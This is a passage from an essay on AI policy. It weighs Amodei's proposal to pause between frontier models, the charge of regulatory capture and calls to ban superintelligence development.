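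Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. Even if AI would end all deaths, the delay would only need to cut the chance of extinction by 0.12 to 0.19 percentage points to break even. A smaller cut would probably be enough, because doctors could use the new model in the meantime. It is harder to say whether two or three months is long enough to find a serious fault. In Gan's scenario, safety research needs at least 17 months to catch up, or about six to nine such waits. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and that power might matter more than the wait if a test went badly.

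His plan assumes that correction is possible but that neither intelligence nor the market will provide it unaided. It also needs governments to act quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree so slow that he takes a day to say hello. If the comparison is right, slowing frontier AI development would help lawmakers as much as researchers.

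### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules and uses them for its own benefit. Rules that require expensive audits, for example, could protect large companies from smaller rivals. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his company.

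The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei runs one of the companies his rules would govern. But a company can profit from a rule that also benefits everyone else. DuPont could profit from the treaty banning CFCs by selling substitutes, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. A more useful question is which companies each rule would burden. The wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly affect companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. Audits are more open to Sacks's objection, but lawmakers could address it by exempting companies whose models are far less advanced.

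We can't tell from the charge of regulatory capture whether AI's harms will correct themselves. Anyone who rejects all such rules on that ground has to rely on companies, customers and existing laws to correct those harms, and markets are poor at correcting harms to people who never bought the product.

### Banning superintelligence

Some people think even a slower race would end badly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. After Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, some American lawmakers said slowing down was not enough and called for a ban and liability laws, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

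Supporters of a ban expect the remedy to come too late unless people have it before they build the system. The statement would allow superintelligence eventually, so its signatories can still believe the problem is soluble. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty with no end date, but they too seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Bostrom notes that they suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help humanity through the transition. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore still expect intelligence to solve the problem, provided it is human and has enough time.

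A ban faces serious practical objections. Bostrom warns that it could drive research into secret military programmes or to countries that care less about safety. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI capability might jump suddenly when it ended, leaving little chance to learn from weaker systems first. Strict worldwide enforcement might avoid some of these problems, but it would need a powerful authority that could itself become oppressive. If that authority never lifted the ban, nobody could continue the research elsewhere.

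A ban only on superintelligence would still let doctors and scientists use today's AI and improve more specialised systems. The only lives lost to the ban would be those that superintelligence could have saved and these systems could not. Supporters would still have to say what evidence would convince them that superintelligence was safe, and how researchers could gather that evidence without building it.
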